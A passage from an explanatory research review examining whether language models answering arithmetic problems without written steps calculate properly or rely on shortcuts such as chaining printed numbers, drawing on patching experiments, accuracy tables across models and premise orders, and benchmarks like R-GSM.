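| 5 | Forward | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 5 | Reverse | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
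| 5 | Random | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The contrast is clearest on five-step problems. The model solved at least 90% of those without a subtrahend step, but on those with two or more it did no better than guessing, which gets about 4% right. Both groups of problems have the same length and the same number of names to match, but chaining works only on those without a subtrahend step.

Premise order also makes little difference when there are no subtrahend steps, as expected if the model is chaining. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model relies on this shortcut instead of reasoning step by step.

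### Patching the shuffled-trained model

The small model trained on shuffled premises was too inaccurate for patching to be useful, so Lin and colleagues took GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on the shuffled problems. They patched it on three-step problems, overwriting one hidden state at a time and again changing only the first number.

They compared four forms of step: number + variable, variable + number, variable - number, and number - variable. With the first three, the effects appeared only at the number tokens and at the position where the model produces its answer. Information about the first number seemed to go straight from the number tokens to that position, in every premise order. With number - variable, an effect also appeared at the variable's token, so information about the variable's value was passing through that token.

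For the first three forms, this directly supports chaining, because the map lacks the series of intermediate stops in the forward-trained model's map. The fourth form suggests that the model does more than chain numbers, since the variable's token matters there and would not if the model only chained numbers. The model seems to skip the intermediate value where it can safely do so and use it where the sign depends on it.

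The lack of an effect at the other variable tokens also doesn't show that the model ignores names. The clean and corrupted problems contain the same letters and differ only in a number. A variable token used only for matching names could therefore have the same hidden state in both runs, and overwriting it would then change nothing. Testing whether the model uses names would require a pair of problems with different letters and the same numbers.

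A blank area on a patching map can also be misleading for more general reasons. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a component's measured effect mixes its own contribution with its interactions with other components. In a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, components whose importance depended on the state of others could be invisible or look more important than they were. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) raises another complication, self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for a change made earlier.

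### What number chaining cannot explain

If the small shuffled-trained model only chained numbers, it would fail on nearly every problem with a subtrahend step. A quarter of two-step problems have one, so chaining would solve about 76% of two-step problems, counting accidental matches. The model solved every two-step problem in every order. It also solved between 73% and 83% of three-step problems with one subtrahend step, while chaining would solve about 4%.

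Order also affects accuracy more than the overall figures show. On three-step problems with two subtrahend steps, accuracy was 35% in forward order and 15% in reverse order. On four-step problems with one subtrahend step, it was 33% and 15%. With 100 problems per figure, gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Pure chaining would produce no gap, and the gaps appear where chaining gives the wrong answer, so the model must be doing something else on at least some of these problems.

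The larger models depart even further from chaining. The table shows their accuracy on five-step problems after training on shuffled premises. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

| Order | Model | 0 subtrahend steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | GPT-2 medium, 25,000 templates per length | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
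| Forward | GPT-2 medium, 50,000 templates per length | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Forward | GPT-2 medium, 500,000 five-step templates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Forward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Reverse | GPT-2 medium, 25,000 templates per length | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Reverse | GPT-2 medium, 50,000 templates per length | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
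| Reverse | GPT-2 medium, 500,000 five-step templates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Reverse | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Random | GPT-2 medium, 25,000 templates per length | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Random | GPT-2 medium, 50,000 templates per length | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Random | GPT-2 medium, 500,000 five-step templates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
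| Random | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

With the standard training set, GPT-2 medium solved 97% of forward-order problems that had three subtrahend steps, while chaining would have solved about 4%. It solved only 6% of such problems in reverse order, so its results cannot support the claim that order hardly matters. Its success in forward order might come from keeping a running total, or from a way of following names that failed when the premises were harder to combine.

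Accuracy fell from 97% to 5% when a fourth subtrahend step was added, which is also odd, because a model that calculates step by step and can manage three such steps should usually manage a fourth. The drop fits better with the parallel method described earlier, if the model had learned to count sign reversals only up to three. Such a model would give particular wrong answers, but Lin and colleagues published accuracies without a breakdown of the errors.

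Qwen2.5-1.5B fits chaining worst of all. On problems with four subtrahend steps, it solved 40% in forward order, 61% in random order and 69% in reverse order. These figures are at least 10 times what chaining would give, though Lin and colleagues count the result as another failure because accuracy still declines as subtrahend steps are added. Qwen also did better in reverse order than in forward order, the opposite of GPT-2 medium, so the two models probably didn't learn the same method.

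### Rare problems as a rival explanation

Problems with many subtrahend steps are hard to solve by chaining, but they are also rare in the training data. Only about 0.4% of the five-step templates have four such steps, and templates with none are 81 times as common. The model may do badly on problems with four subtrahend steps because it has seen few examples.

The experiments with more data give this explanation some support. The 25,000 five-step templates include about 100 with four subtrahend steps, 50,000 include about 200, and 500,000 include about 2,000. GPT-2 medium's accuracy on such problems in forward order rose from 5% to 25% to 47%. Accuracy rose even more on reverse-order problems with three subtrahend steps, from 6% to 85% when the number of templates doubled. The model had the same number of layers throughout, so a shortage of layers can't have caused the 6%.

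Lin and colleagues interpret the same figures differently. They say more data gives a slight boost at the lengths the model trained on but doesn't fix the underlying flaw, since the model still fails when most of the variables are subtrahends. They also tested the model on six-step problems in random order and found that it still had difficulty as they added subtrahend steps. A rise from 6% to 85% seems more than slight, but they have a point about the hardest problems, where accuracy stayed below 50% even with 20 times as many examples.

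Their forward-trained model provides stronger evidence against rarity as the explanation. It was trained on the same templates, with the same 0.4% share, but still solved almost every five-step problem. It also did well on seven-step problems, some of which contain more subtrahend steps than any training problem. A model that has learned to do a single step can handle rare combinations, because a quarter of all steps are the difficult kind and training therefore includes many examples of them.

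So rarity can only be part of the explanation. It matters if the model has learned whole sign patterns instead of a rule for one step, and learning sign patterns is close to what Lin and colleagues mean by a shortcut. The remaining disagreement is about training. Lin and colleagues hold that a model trained on shuffled premises does not learn the rule for a single step, while the other view is that it would with more examples or a better mixture.

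Results from related tasks make the second view plausible. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models from scratch, also with rotary position embeddings, on questions such as "Who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor?" The training text stated each fact separately, and the models had to answer new combinations directly. In the larger of two datasets, the models needed 10 times as many training questions to combine three facts as to combine two, and 100 times as many to combine four as to combine two.

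The four-fact model got 6.3% of answers right with 50 times the base amount of data, and all of them right with 100 times. Anyone who had stopped at 50 times could have concluded that the model was unable to learn the task. With 100 times the data, the model looked up the connecting people one after another in successive layers. Yao and colleagues traced the need for data mainly to the number of possible combinations of relations. When they fixed the first two relations in every question, the base amount was enough for four facts as well. Shuffling the premises also multiplies the combinations a model has to handle, although Yao and colleagues studied memorised facts, not equations printed in the problem.

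To use an item in a given position, a model may also need to have seen it there in training. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained a GPT-2 model on questions that combine two facts. If a fact never came second in a training question, the model could not use it second in a new question, even if it had seen the fact alone or in first place. The more often a fact came second in training, the sooner the model learned to use it there. By analogy, a model trained on 3 - a in an easy position might still fail on it in the middle of a shuffled five-step problem.

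The larger training sets don't isolate the effect of rarity. If the generator stayed the same, about 0.4% of the five-step templates in each set had four subtrahend steps, and only the number of examples grew. A better experiment would keep the total fixed and include equally many templates for each number of subtrahend steps. Rarity would be the better explanation if accuracy on four subtrahend steps then rose to the level of the other problems, but if it stayed low, the case for a deeper limitation would be much stronger.

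### Learning to follow names without arithmetic

According to Lin and colleagues, shuffled premises require the model to track the variables before calculating, and it fails to learn this. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied only the tracking, or variable binding, which means connecting a name with its value. They trained a transformer from scratch on 17-line programs. The first 16 lines each set a variable to a number or to another variable, and the last line queries one variable's value. A short version might be a = 1, b = a, d = 2, e = d, c = b, followed by a query for c. The answer is 1, and the lines about d and e are distractors.

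The model resembles the one in the arithmetic study, with 12 layers and rotary position embeddings. It trained on 450,000 programs in which finding the answer takes one to four assignments, or hops. Training went through three phases.

| Phase | Accuracy | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Up to step 800 | About 12% | Printed a number, but not a systematically chosen one |
| Steps 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Favoured numbers assigned in the first two lines |
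| From step 34,000 | 99%, later over 99.9% | Followed the assignments to the right number |

In the second phase, the model used a positional shortcut. Long chains of assignments tend to start early in the program, so the number on the first line is often the answer. The model was right more than 90% of the time when the answer was there. If Wu and colleagues had stopped training at step 14,000, they would have had good evidence that their model relied on a shortcut and no sign that it would soon learn something better. They repeated the training from six random starting points and saw the same three phases each time.

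The researchers confirmed the change with patching. They altered the number at the start of a chain and checked whether overwriting a hidden state made the model print the new number. In the finished model, the number moved along the chain from one assignment to the next, mostly between layers 6 and 9. The model could also follow chains of up to 13 assignments when the answer was not on one of the first two lines.

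When the answer was on the first line, the model still used the shortcut of sending that number directly to the output. It used the general method only when the shortcut would have been wrong. The shortcut caused errors on programs of unfamiliar length, and accuracy on first-line answers dropped sharply in programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. It is reasonable to guess that GPT-2 medium also uses a mixture of this kind on shuffled arithmetic, since its patching maps look like chaining except where chaining would fail.

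Wu and colleagues' task is easier because the model only has to copy a number and because a program never uses a variable before defining it. Every intermediate value is therefore the same as the answer, and there are no signs to get wrong. Distractors separate the relevant lines, so a running total would not work, but the programs never use the reverse or shuffled orders that make arithmetic problems harder. The study therefore shows that a small transformer can learn to follow names over several steps, but not that it can calculate at each step.

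In early experiments with simpler programs, Wu and colleagues found that their models could do well with surface patterns alone, so they added long distractor chains to the training data to prevent this. Lin and colleagues' generator does not prevent the chaining shortcut. Almost a third of its five-step training problems contain no subtrahend step, and chaining solves all of these.

*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) combines variable lookup with arithmetic. Each problem assigns numbers to several variables and ends with one sum to compute modulo 59, as in c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19. A two-layer transformer got over 98% right, whether the sum contained zero, one or two variables. It first learned to add plain numbers, and later learned to look up variables and feed their values into the same adding mechanism. It also got 99.4% right on sums that had not appeared in training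 in any form.

So a small model that answers directly can combine a lookup with a calculation. Exoo and colleagues also found that their model learned sums of two variables only if training contained at least about one such problem for every five sums of plain numbers. This threshold is relevant to the rarity question because the five-step arithmetic data has one template with four subtrahend steps for every 81 with none. It doesn't carry over directly, though, because Exoo and colleagues' problems have a single addition, no subtraction, and no variable defined by another variable.

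An older task called LEGO (Learning Equality and Group Operations) includes sign reversals in shuffled chains. In *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022) gave models clauses such as a = +1, b = -a and e = +b in random order and asked for the value of every variable, which is always 1 or -1. Two models learned to solve new problems with 12 clauses: BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, and ALBERT, a version of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer.

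Good accuracy at the trained length again hid a shortcut. When only the first six variables of each chain counted in training, BERT did only slightly better than guessing on the seventh, while ALBERT was nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth. Zhang and colleagues found evidence that models like BERT could compute the last variable without working out the ones in between. This shortcut, the LEGO equivalent of number chaining, works because the last variable is 1 if the total number of minus signs is even and -1 if it is odd, regardless of premise order and variable names. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, which seems to favour repeating one step instead.

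*Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) found the same difference on chains of four clauses. Both models reached 100% on these, but on the fifth and sixth variables BERT was at chance while ALBERT could continue the chain. Both models failed at first when they were trained on new material that required combining what they had learned before. Combining the material gradually during training fixed this for ALBERT but not for BERT, whose shortcut had become entrenched.

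The LEGO models were trained on the correct value of every variable in the supervised part of the chain, while the arithmetic models were trained only on the final answer. The LEGO variables also had two possible values instead of 23. Even so, the comparison suggests training an ALBERT-style model, which shares weights across layers, on the same shuffled equations. Lin and colleagues did not try this. Their GPT-2 and Qwen models have separate weights in each layer, so a rule for one step learned in an early layer is not automatically available in a later one. The experiment would show whether this is part of the reason those models failed.

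## Testing general language models that must answer at once

The training data of commercial chatbots must contain problems with premises in many orders. If training on mixed orders makes a small model more likely to chain numbers, it might have the same effect on a large one. Lin and colleagues therefore tested four general models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two with publicly available weights, Meta's Llama-3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

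All four date from 2024, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The test still matters because no one appears to have published a repeat of it on newer models.

### How the four models scored

The prompt contained no solved examples. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model pick its most probable token every time. They excluded replies that showed intermediate steps when calculating the scores, which may slightly raise a model's score if it tends to write out its steps on problems that are hard for it.

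They chose three-step problems after a trial with four-step ones. In the trial, GPT-4o solved less than 35% of problems with a single subtrahend step, and the open models did only slightly better than guessing. The final test had 100 problems for each number of subtrahend steps (none, one or two), and every problem appeared in forward, reverse and shuffled order.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% on problems without subtrahend steps to about 30% on problems with two, whatever the order of the premises. All four models did badly on problems with two such steps, and the open models did worse than the closed ones. Changing the order made much less difference than adding subtrahend steps.

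Lin and colleagues also put the problems to GPT-4o and Claude as sentences about apples, with similar results.

| Model | Order | 0 subtrahend steps | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Forward | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | Reverse | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | Shuffled | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Forward | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reverse | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
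| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Shuffled | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.20 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the models probably rely on shortcuts. Their comparison of the two effects is fair, since two subtrahend steps lowered Claude's score by 63 points in forward order, while reversing the premises lowered it by only 7 points when there were no subtrahend steps. But order still mattered, because reversing the premises on problems with two subtrahend steps lowered Claude's score from 35% to 5%, whereas pure chaining would give the same score in both orders.

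### How much of this chaining can explain

The scores that pure chaining would get can be calculated. Suppose Lin and colleagues generated problems at random, as they did for their small models, and discarded any with a value outside the range 0 to 22. Counting the accidental matches then gives these expected scores:

| Method | 0 subtrahend steps | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed-sign chaining | 100% | 7% | 0.5% |
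| Own-operator chaining | 100% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Own-operator chaining, dropping any minus sign from the answer | 100% | 54% | 12% |

The last row matters because own-operator chaining gives the right answer if the model drops the minus sign and the only subtrahend step comes last. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) found that models that added almost perfectly often left out the minus sign when a subtraction had a negative result. Instruction-tuned models mostly avoided this mistake, and all four models tested here are instruction-tuned, but the apple wording could still discourage a negative answer.

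Chaining with dropped signs could achieve GPT-4o's scores with one subtrahend step (33% to 47%), but not Claude's (64% to 79%). With two subtrahend steps, both models scored well above 12% in forward order, so they must have done something other than chaining on some of these problems. Claude's 5% in reverse order is consistent with chaining, but also with guessing.

A model that works step by step could produce similar scores if it often got one kind of step wrong. If GPT-4o got each subtrahend step wrong about half the time, its forward-order accuracy would fall from 94% to 47% with one such step and about 24% with two, close to the 47% and 28% in the table. This explanation doesn't fit Claude, which lost a fifth of its accuracy with the first subtrahend step and more than half of what remained with the second.

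It isn't clear why 3 - a is so much harder than a - 3 for a model that already has the value of a. Models may have had less practice with 3 - a, because everyday word problems usually subtract a number from a running quantity (she had some apples and gave away three) and rarely subtract the running quantity from a number. Negative numbers can't explain the difference, at least for a model that works through the steps correctly, because all the intermediate values are zero or positive.

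Lin and colleagues' other evidence for number chaining comes from comparing problems of different lengths. GPT-4o's accuracy on forward-order problems without subtrahend steps declined gradually as the problems got longer, but at nine steps it was still higher than on three-step problems with two subtrahend steps. The number of steps therefore can't be the main source of difficulty. A model that kept a reliable running total would have solved both kinds of problem, while one that chained numbers would have solved only the nine-step ones.

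*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that a transformer could in theory look up and add a list of numbers in parallel, with a fixed number of layers. In its experiments, however, frontier models without written reasoning failed after more than a few such additions. GPT-4o's nine-step result therefore fits chaining well, but a step-by-step model that is particularly weak on k - v would show the same contrast.

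### Reversed and scaled equations

Yu (2024) found a much larger effect of premise order in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* One of the two models tested was Qwen2.5-72B, which Lin and colleagues also used, though Yu ran a compressed version. The other was a version of Mistral 7B that other researchers had trained to internalise its steps by gradually removing the written steps until the model went straight from the question to the answer.

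Yu's problems begin with a given value, and each later premise adds a number to the previous result or subtracts one from it, for example:

w = 7, x = w - 4, y = x + 6, z = y - 1

The values are 7, 3, 9 and 8. Yu counts the given value as a step, so this is a four-step problem. Yu presented the problems in their original form, with the equations in reverse order, and with every number divided by 10. The table shows the percentage of direct answers that were correct.

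| Model | Steps | Original | Reversed | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 99.8 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4 | 83.2 | 41.9 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5 | 65.2 | 14.9 | 59.1 |
| Mistral, trained to internalise steps | 3 | 78.2 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Mistral, trained to internalise steps | 4 | 31.9 | 4.7 | 15.2 |
| Mistral, trained to internalise steps | 5 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 5.4 |

Yu tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. When they could write out their working, all of them got nearly 100% of the problems right at every length and in every format.

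Mistral's results are weak evidence about the effect of order in particular. On three-step problems, dividing the numbers by 10 hurt its performance slightly more than reversing the equations, although dividing the numbers changes neither the order nor the method of solution. The model seems to depend on problems having a familiar form. Qwen handled decimals much better. On five-step problems, dividing the numbers lowered its score by 6 points and reversing the equations lowered it by 50, so the order itself was the problem.

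### What sensitivity to premise order shows

Lin and colleagues take a small effect of premise order on a model as a sign of chaining, while Yu takes a large effect as a sign of unreliable reasoning. Both conclude from these opposite observations that models answering directly don't reason properly.

Yu generated the sequence of results first and then worked out which number to add or subtract at each step, so a variable is never subtracted. Chaining the numbers in any order thus solves all of Yu's problems. In reverse order, the example becomes -1 + 6 - 4 + 7, which is still 8. If Qwen had simply chained the numbers, reversing the equations shouldn't have mattered, yet at five steps its number of correct answers fell by more than three-quarters.

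Someone defending the chaining explanation could reply that the sum is harder in reverse order. A model that adds from left to right gets 7, 3, 9, 8 in forward order but -1, 5, 1, 8 in reverse. Each reverse subtotal before the last is the final answer minus one of the forward subtotals, so it is negative whenever that forward subtotal is larger than the answer. Yu kept all the results between 0 and 19 because negative values had been harder to detect inside the models in early trials, but reversing the order can bring negative values back for a model that chains.

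But negative subtotals are not much more common in reversed five-step problems (about 77%) than in reversed three-step ones (about 64%). Qwen still solved 89% of the reversed three-step problems, so it must have solved most of those in which chaining would produce a negative subtotal. Negative subtotals therefore seem unlikely to explain its sharp drop in accuracy at five steps.

A running total doesn't fit Qwen's results well either. If the total restarts at the given value, the method ends on 7 in the reversed example and would be right on only about one problem in 20. Qwen did far better than that at three steps and somewhat better at five.

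The results better fit a model that follows the names but has limited capacity. In forward order, it can calculate each value as it reads. In reverse order, it has to do all the calculations in the few tokens before the answer. It might have enough layers to do this for three equations but not for five. This is an inference from the accuracy figures, and neither study tested it.

Both studies found small effects of premise order on three-equation problems without subtrahend steps, which makes their results easier to reconcile. Reversal lowered GPT-4o's score by 1 point and Claude's by 7 in the apple version, and Qwen's by 11 in Yu's test. Lin and colleagues didn't vary premise order in longer problems when they tested general models, so they could not have seen the collapse that Yu found.

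However, the comparison depends on whether one counts equations or calculations. A three-step problem in Lin and colleagues' test begins with a sum such as 6 + 2, so it contains three calculations, while Yu's three-step problems contain two. Yu's four-step problems contain three calculations, and reversal lowered Qwen's score on them by 41 points. Counting equations seems more appropriate for studying order, since reversal changes how the equations link up without changing the amount of arithmetic. But the studies also used different prompts, and the 1-point and 7-point effects come from models other than Qwen, so length may not account for the whole difference.

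If this reading is right, each study concludes too much from the effect of premise order. A small effect at three steps is weak evidence of chaining, because a model that follows names and has spare capacity would show it too. The drop on subtrahend steps is better evidence. A large effect shows that direct answers are unreliable in practice, as Yu says, but not that the model is ignoring the intermediate values. Yu used probes to look for those values inside the models and found them in Mistral but mostly not in Qwen, yet Mistral lost more accuracy on reversed three-step problems.

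One could test the explanation by giving a model nine-step problems without subtrahend steps, in both forward and reverse order. A model that chains should do about equally well on both, while a model with a limited capacity for following names should do much worse on the reversed problems.

### Comparing the wrong answers with the chained sum

Lin and colleagues report how often the models were wrong but not which wrong answers they gave, so readers can't tell whether those answers equal the chained sum. Comparing the two is the most useful check still to run, and it doesn't require access to the models' internals.

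For the problem a = 6 + 2, b = 13 - a, c = 14 - b, the correct answer is 9. Printed-sign chaining gives 35, and own-operator chaining gives -19, or 19 if the model drops the minus sign. A model that mostly gives one of these wrong answers on such problems is probably making the corresponding sign error. If its answers are mostly 8 or 10, it is handling the signs correctly but making small arithmetic mistakes.

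With 100 problems in each group, the apple test alone produced about 417 wrong answers from GPT-4o and 330 from Claude on problems with subtrahend steps, which would be plenty to examine. A researcher should count exact matches separately for chaining with and without the minus sign, because combining them could hide a consistent pattern.

Some wrong answers will match the prediction by chance. The chance rate of about 5% for random errors in arithmetic modulo 23 doesn't apply to a general model, which can print any number. The researcher can estimate the model's chance rate by comparing each wrong answer with the prediction for a different problem from the same group. If 60% of the wrong answers match their own problem's chained sum and only 4% match another problem's, chance is not a plausible explanation.

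The same approach would work on Yu's reversed problems. Chaining predicts the correct answer on these problems, so wrong answers can't confirm that the model chains, but they could show that it keeps a running total. If Qwen's errors on the five-step problems mostly repeat the given value from the last line, that line probably replaced everything before it in the running total.

Lin and colleagues give one combined score for problems whose only subtrahend step comes last and problems where it comes earlier. Separate scores would also help show whether GPT-4o chains the numbers and drops minus signs. If it does, it should solve nearly all the problems where the subtrahend step comes last and very few of the others. If the subtrahend step is just hard for it, the position should matter much less.

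A step-by-step model that treats 3 - a as a - 3 could give the same wrong answers as own-operator chaining, though any other wrong answers would be evidence against chaining.

### Direct answers from newer models

Researchers have tested several models from 2025 and 2026 on arithmetic they had to answer immediately, though not with Lin and colleagues' problems. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models this way on 1,000 expressions with five to seven nested operations (brackets inside brackets). Each prompt included 10 solved examples.

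OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 99.8% right. Claude Opus 4.6 got 61.7%, Google's Gemini 3 Flash 51.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 45.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 31.5% and GPT-5.2 23.2%. The seven open-weight models scored between 11.0% and 34.5%. Baherwani and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these scores, partly because they couldn't control how each provider ran its model. They also couldn't write the start of the reply for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, as they did for the others, so those three scores may reflect selection effects.

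The study focuses mainly on filler tokens, meaningless text between the question and the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler is the same for every problem, so it contains no working, but it gives the model more tokens to process before it answers. Filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 45.8% to 57.0% and Opus 4.6's from 61.7% to 91.7%. None of the open-weight models gained more than 1.5 points on the arithmetic.

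Baherwani and colleagues cite earlier work in which filler helped only models trained with it. They credit Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, with showing in 2025 that recent frontier models could benefit without such training, and that repeating the question also helped. They don't attribute all of the benefit to extra computation, because filler also changes the positions of tokens and which tokens the model attends to. In one multiplication test with an open model, the benefit remained even when the filler tokens could not attend to the question.

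The nested expressions have no variable names and no premises to reorder, so a high score on them doesn't show that a model can follow names through shuffled equations. The published results also don't give a separate score for expressions that subtract a bracket, the closest equivalent to subtracting a variable. Still, simple number chaining is unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's score, because ignoring the brackets would often give the wrong answer and the model was almost never wrong.

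Filler and repeats would be useful additions to Lin and colleagues' test. When a prompt contains a reversed problem twice, the model has already read all the other equations by the time it reads the first one again. If repeating the problem recovered most of the accuracy lost to reversal, that would suggest the loss came from reading the text in only one direction. If accuracy on subtrahend steps stayed low with both filler and repeats, a shortage of computation would be a less convincing explanation for those errors.

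The forum post *Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought* estimates how many dependent steps a model can carry out without writing anything. Its author changed the running value after each step of a problem and counted the steps at which this altered the final answer. The count can be smaller than the number of operations, because a model can work out two separate brackets at the same time. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra managed about 7.2 arithmetic steps with 50% accuracy, and the next best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, managed about 4.1.

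The author says the research relied heavily on language models and that the exact figures depend somewhat on choices made during it. The estimates were least accurate for Astra, where the predicted depth differed from the measured depth by roughly 30% on two of the tests. Xu (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, found a similar limit on a different task, finding a path through a network, where GPT-5.4 could plan seven steps ahead after seeing a few solved examples.

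Several of the Astra problems are harder to solve by a shortcut than Lin and colleagues' equations. One starts from 12 and applies six rules in turn, such as halving the number if it is even and adding 5 if it is odd. A model can't get the answer just by adding and subtracting the printed numbers, because each operation depends on the value before it. Astra solved this problem and none of the next 35 models did, but the author chose it for that reason, so it doesn't show how often Astra succeeds.

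Astra also solved a problem with both names and unordered premises. The problem lists 18 distances between markers on a trail, one of them wrong, and asks for the correct distance. The solver has to match the markers' names across the list to find the inconsistency, and can then get the answer with a short sum. This is some evidence that a recent model can follow names without writing steps, though it again comes from a single selected problem.

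The Astra post doesn't report scores by premise order or by the number of subtracted results. In a reply to a commenter, its author describes a related experiment in which Astra had to apply a rule to each of 2,000 groups of numbers and find the largest result. The model had some success whether the rule came before or after the list, but did noticeably better when it came before. Putting the rule last poses a similar difficulty to reversing the premises, because in both cases the model reads most of the material before it knows what to do with it.

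The author suspects that Astra runs its layers more than once for each token, which would allow more steps in a row, but calls this unproven. The commenter suggested that OpenAI may simply have trained Astra on many synthetic problems of this type. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know whether the models they tested were trained on similar problems, because the companies don't disclose this.

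## Reordering and altering word problems

Most of the evidence about reordered word problems comes from models that could write out their steps, and it shows that they tend to use numbers in the order they appear. This evidence doesn't show how a model computes an answer directly, without writing out steps. In tests of direct answers, reversing the equations made little difference in some cases and a large difference in others.

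### The R-GSM pairs

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called R-GSM from GSM8K test problems that have at least five sentences. They left the last sentence in place, reordered the others, made small edits for grammar, and checked by hand that the answer stayed the same. This gave them 220 pairs of problems. Most problems have only five sentences, and none has more than eight.

They tested four models, all from 2023 or earlier, with the problem text and no further instructions. The replies they published contain written working. The problem counts in the last two columns of the table were calculated from the published percentages.

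| Model | Original order | Reordered | Solved only in original order | Solved only when reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% | 21 | 1 |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% | 23 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% | 45 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% | 52 | 18 |

Chen and colleagues also report that GPT-3.5-turbo failed more than 35% of the reordered problems whose originals it had solved. That figure leaves out the problems it solved only after reordering. Almost any rewording will make some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct, so the net drop of about 15 points is the fairer measure.

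### Using numbers in printed order

All four models solved one problem in its original form but failed it after reordering. In the reordered version, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills. After getting home, he uses half of the remaining bills to pay a bill, then triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. The fact that he lost 10 bills while getting home appears only after these steps. The question is how many $5 bills he has.

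The loss appears last in the problem but happens second. The table compares the correct calculation with Chen and colleagues' example of the mistake.

| Correct calculation | Calculation in printed order |
|---|---|
| $1,000 is 50 bills | $1,000 is 50 bills |
| He loses 10, leaving 40 | He spends half, leaving 25, or $500 |
| He spends half, leaving 20, or $400 | He triples it to $1,500 |
| He triples it to $1,200 | He changes it into 300 $5 bills |
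| He changes it into 240 $5 bills | He loses 10, leaving 290 |

The mistake also turns ten lost $20 bills into ten lost $5 bills. The model wrote down an intermediate value at every step, so it kept a running total rather than chaining the numbers.

Chen and colleagues call this kind of error a failure to follow temporal order. Their other named class, unknown quantities, covers errors that occur when a sentence depends on a number the text gives only later. In a reordered problem about pets, the number of gerbils depended on the number of fish, which the text described later. GPT-3.5-turbo instead used the number of rabbits, which it had just calculated.

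Temporal errors account for 45% of GPT-4-turbo's failures on reordered problems, and errors involving unknown quantities account for another 15%. The model failed only about 20 problems, so these shares amount to about nine and three problems. For the other models, the two error types together make up between 39% and 48% of failures, and the rest are classed as "others". Chen and colleagues say the errors are primarily due to using numbers in sequential order, but their categories show this directly only for GPT-4-turbo.

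Some of the errors under "others" look similar. In one problem, a student has to hand in his homework unless a substitute teacher comes (a 50% chance), the normal teacher gives everyone an extension (40%), or he talks her into a personal one (20%). The probability that he has to hand it in is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24%. When the sentence about the class extension came before the one about the substitute, GPT-4-turbo calculated 0.6 × 0.8 and answered 48%.

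In other cases, the new order seems to have affected how the model read a sentence. In one problem, a rink has 12 red bumper cars, 2 fewer green ones, 3 times as many blue as green, and some yellow ones, for a total of 75. The correct number of yellow cars is 23. When the sentence "The rink also has yellow cars" was moved before the one about blue cars, GPT-4-turbo applied the tripling to the yellow cars, left out the blue cars, and answered 53.

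Equations don't have this problem, because b = 3 - a means the same thing wherever it appears. Yu's Qwen models solved nearly all the reversed equations once they could write out their steps. Much of the drop on R-GSM may therefore come from interpreting sentences in unusual places rather than from having to look back for a number. However, the two studies used different models and problems, so the comparison is only suggestive.

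### Orderings that had already made a model fail

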